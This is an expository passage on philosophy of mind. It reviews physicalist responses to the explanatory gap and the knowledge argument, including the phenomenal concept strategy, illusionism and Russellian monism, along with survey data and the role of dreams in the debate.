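### Identities and the demand for explanation

Many physicalists answer Levine by denying that an identity needs an explanation. People can ask why Samuel Clemens used the name Mark Twain, or how anyone knows that Twain and Clemens were the same man, but it makes no sense to ask why he was himself. Likewise, if water is H₂O, nothing makes water accompany H₂O. If a sensation of red is a pattern of brain activity, it makes no sense to ask why the pattern "gives rise to" the sensation, because that question assumes there are two things.

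This reply is correct about identities, and it shows that some ways of asking the question assume dualism. But people still need a reason to accept an identity. Chemists have one for water, because someone who knew how H₂O molecules behave, and that water is the liquid that fills rivers and freezes at 0°C, could work out that water is H₂O. Mary knows all about the red pattern but apparently cannot work out from this that the pattern is what it is like to see red.

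A perfect match between sensations and brain activity would support the identity theory, which holds that sensations are brain activity. If two things always occur together and have the same causes and effects, the simplest explanation may be that they are one thing, as the Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus. This is a good argument, but it does not remove the feeling that something remains unexplained, so physicalists have also tried to explain that feeling.

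### The phenomenal concept strategy

A person can think about the same thing in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called John who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam without realising that *he* is. When he finds out, he learns something, but many philosophers would say it is not a new fact about where anyone is.

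Defenders of the *phenomenal concept strategy* say the same about Mary. She had a scientific concept of the brain process before her release. When she sees red, or dreams of it, she gains a *phenomenal concept* of the same process, which she can use only because she has had the experience. Reasoning cannot connect the two concepts, so she finds a gap even though both refer to the same process. Chalmers writes in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that, if the strategy works, physicalists might have no direct explanation of consciousness, but they would have a physical explanation of why people find a gap.

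His objection is a dilemma. Let C be the claim that people have phenomenal concepts with whatever features the strategy requires:

1. Either we can conceive of physical copies of ourselves for whom C is false, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why C is true of us.
3. If we cannot, C is also true of zombies. But zombies do not know what experience is like, as we do, so C does not explain our knowledge.
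4. Therefore, either the physical facts do not explain C, or C does not explain our knowledge.

In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) disputes the third line, arguing that Chalmers is wrong about *why* zombies could not share our situation. One could develop such an objection by comparing two people who each believe that their car is parked outside. If a thief has just taken one of the cars, the two may still reason equally well. Similarly, a zombie might use its concepts exactly as we do and be wrong only because it has no experiences for them to pick out. In that case, phenomenal concepts could still explain why both we and the zombies would think there was a gap.

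Chalmers can answer that Mary's knowledge of red is more direct than anyone's knowledge of a parked car, since she seems to be aware of the redness itself. Some physicalists agree that she is directly acquainted with it. Gertler (2019), in *Acquaintance, parsimony, and epiphenomenalism*, argues that these physicalists face special obstacles if they also appeal to simplicity, as Smart did. She also doubts that mental causation favours physicalism as clearly as they suppose. The phenomenal concept strategy therefore blocks a quick inference to dualism, by showing that a gap in understanding need not be a gap in nature, but it does not prove that the two concepts refer to the same thing.

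### Illusionism

Illusionists, more radically, deny that experiences have the special felt qualities that seem so hard to explain. Kammerer combines physicalism with the claim that introspection misleads people about their own experiences. On this view, the woman's brain responds to the apple, classifies it as red and prepares her to act. It also monitors some of this activity and wrongly represents it as having an indescribable inner redness. Scientists would then have to explain only why people believe in that quality, which Chalmers would count as an easy problem.

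Perhaps everyone is wrongly convinced that experiences contain felt redness. This would seem similar to the woman's dream, in which she was convinced that there was an apple in front of her when there was none.

Chalmers objects that theories which deny experience "solve" the problem by "ducking the question". On his view, experience is what a theory has to explain, so nobody can discard it for being hard to explain. The comparison with dreams also seems to fail, because the woman really had an experience of an apple, even though the apple was unreal. If felt redness is an illusion too, having that illusion seems to require an experience.

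Illusionists reply that this objection assumes every illusion is an experience with a felt quality. They say redness "seems" present only in the sense that the brain represents it as present and the person believes it is. This makes their view consistent, but it is hardest to accept for pain. Illusionists can accept that a dreamed burn is a real state that makes the dreamer desperate to escape, but they have to deny that it hurts in the way she thinks it does. Few people will find this denial easier to believe than the claim that physicalists have not yet explained pain.

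### Russellian monism

Bertrand Russell observed that physicists describe what matter does but not what it is in itself. They define electric charge, for example, as whatever makes particles attract and repel each other in certain ways. Russellian monists suggest that the inner nature of matter is experience, or something from which experience can arise. The felt redness would then be part of the inner nature of the brain activity that matches a sensation of red, hidden from anyone who studies that activity from outside.

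Saad (2024) points out in *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?* that the knowledge argument leads to dualism only with the further assumption that experiences do not underlie physical states. Some Russellian monists reject this assumption. They can say that Mary lacked a fact about the brain that no physics book contains, and that the woman's sensation helped to cause her report, because the sensation was the inner nature of what moved her lips.

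The main difficulty for Russellian monists is to explain how the inner natures of countless particles combine into one person's experience of an apple. The particles in the sleeping woman's brain have the same inner nature all night, yet she apparently experiences an apple at three o'clock and nothing an hour later. Russellian monists therefore need to explain why one arrangement of these particles produces a dream and another does not, which is much like Chalmers's question about the laws of experience.

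### Surveys of opinion

In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about half favoured physicalism about consciousness, but they were divided over which form of it to accept. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) gives 33 per cent for functionalism, 13 per cent for the identity theory and less than 5 per cent for eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism. Asked whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62 per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. If roughly the same people answered both questions, some physicalists must accept that there is a hard problem.

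Of the philosophers surveyed, 37 per cent thought zombies conceivable but not possible, 24 per cent thought them possible and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable. The most common view is therefore that zombies are conceivable but that this does not show physicalism is false.

Consciousness researchers also disagree considerably over how to define consciousness and how to study it, according to a survey of 166 people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. The respondents included neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, but people who attend such meetings may not be typical of scientists in general.

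In another survey, 82 per cent of respondents from the public said that Mary, while in her room, would not know what it is like to see red, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports that people generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. These results show that people other than philosophers share the intuition about Mary, but not that it is correct. Physicalists can share it too.

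### Whether dreams strengthen the case against physicalism

All the arguments against physicalism in this debate apply equally well to waking sensations. Levine used pain, Jackson used a tomato seen in daylight, and a zombie is as conceivable awake as asleep. Someone convinced by these arguments therefore does not need the example of dreams, and any objection to them applies to dreams too.

Dreams do rule out one reply to the problem. On this reply, the redness the woman sees belongs to the surface of the apple on her table, and Mary's books merely failed to put Mary in contact with redness. But a dreamed apple has no surface, so if Mary could learn what red is like from a dream, she lacked something other than contact with red things or the light they reflect. This adds to the difficulty that dreams already pose for theories of seeing like Stoneham's. However, a red after-image raises the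 same difficulty, and a person can describe it while awake instead of remembering it from the night before.

Dreams may also make zombies easier to imagine. Malcolm and Dennett both suggested that people might describe dreams they had never experienced. Many people find this at least coherent, and a zombie would always be reporting experiences it had not had. But Dennett thought that an unconscious sleeping brain differs physically from a conscious waking one, so his theory gives no reason to think that two physically identical brains could differ in what they experience.
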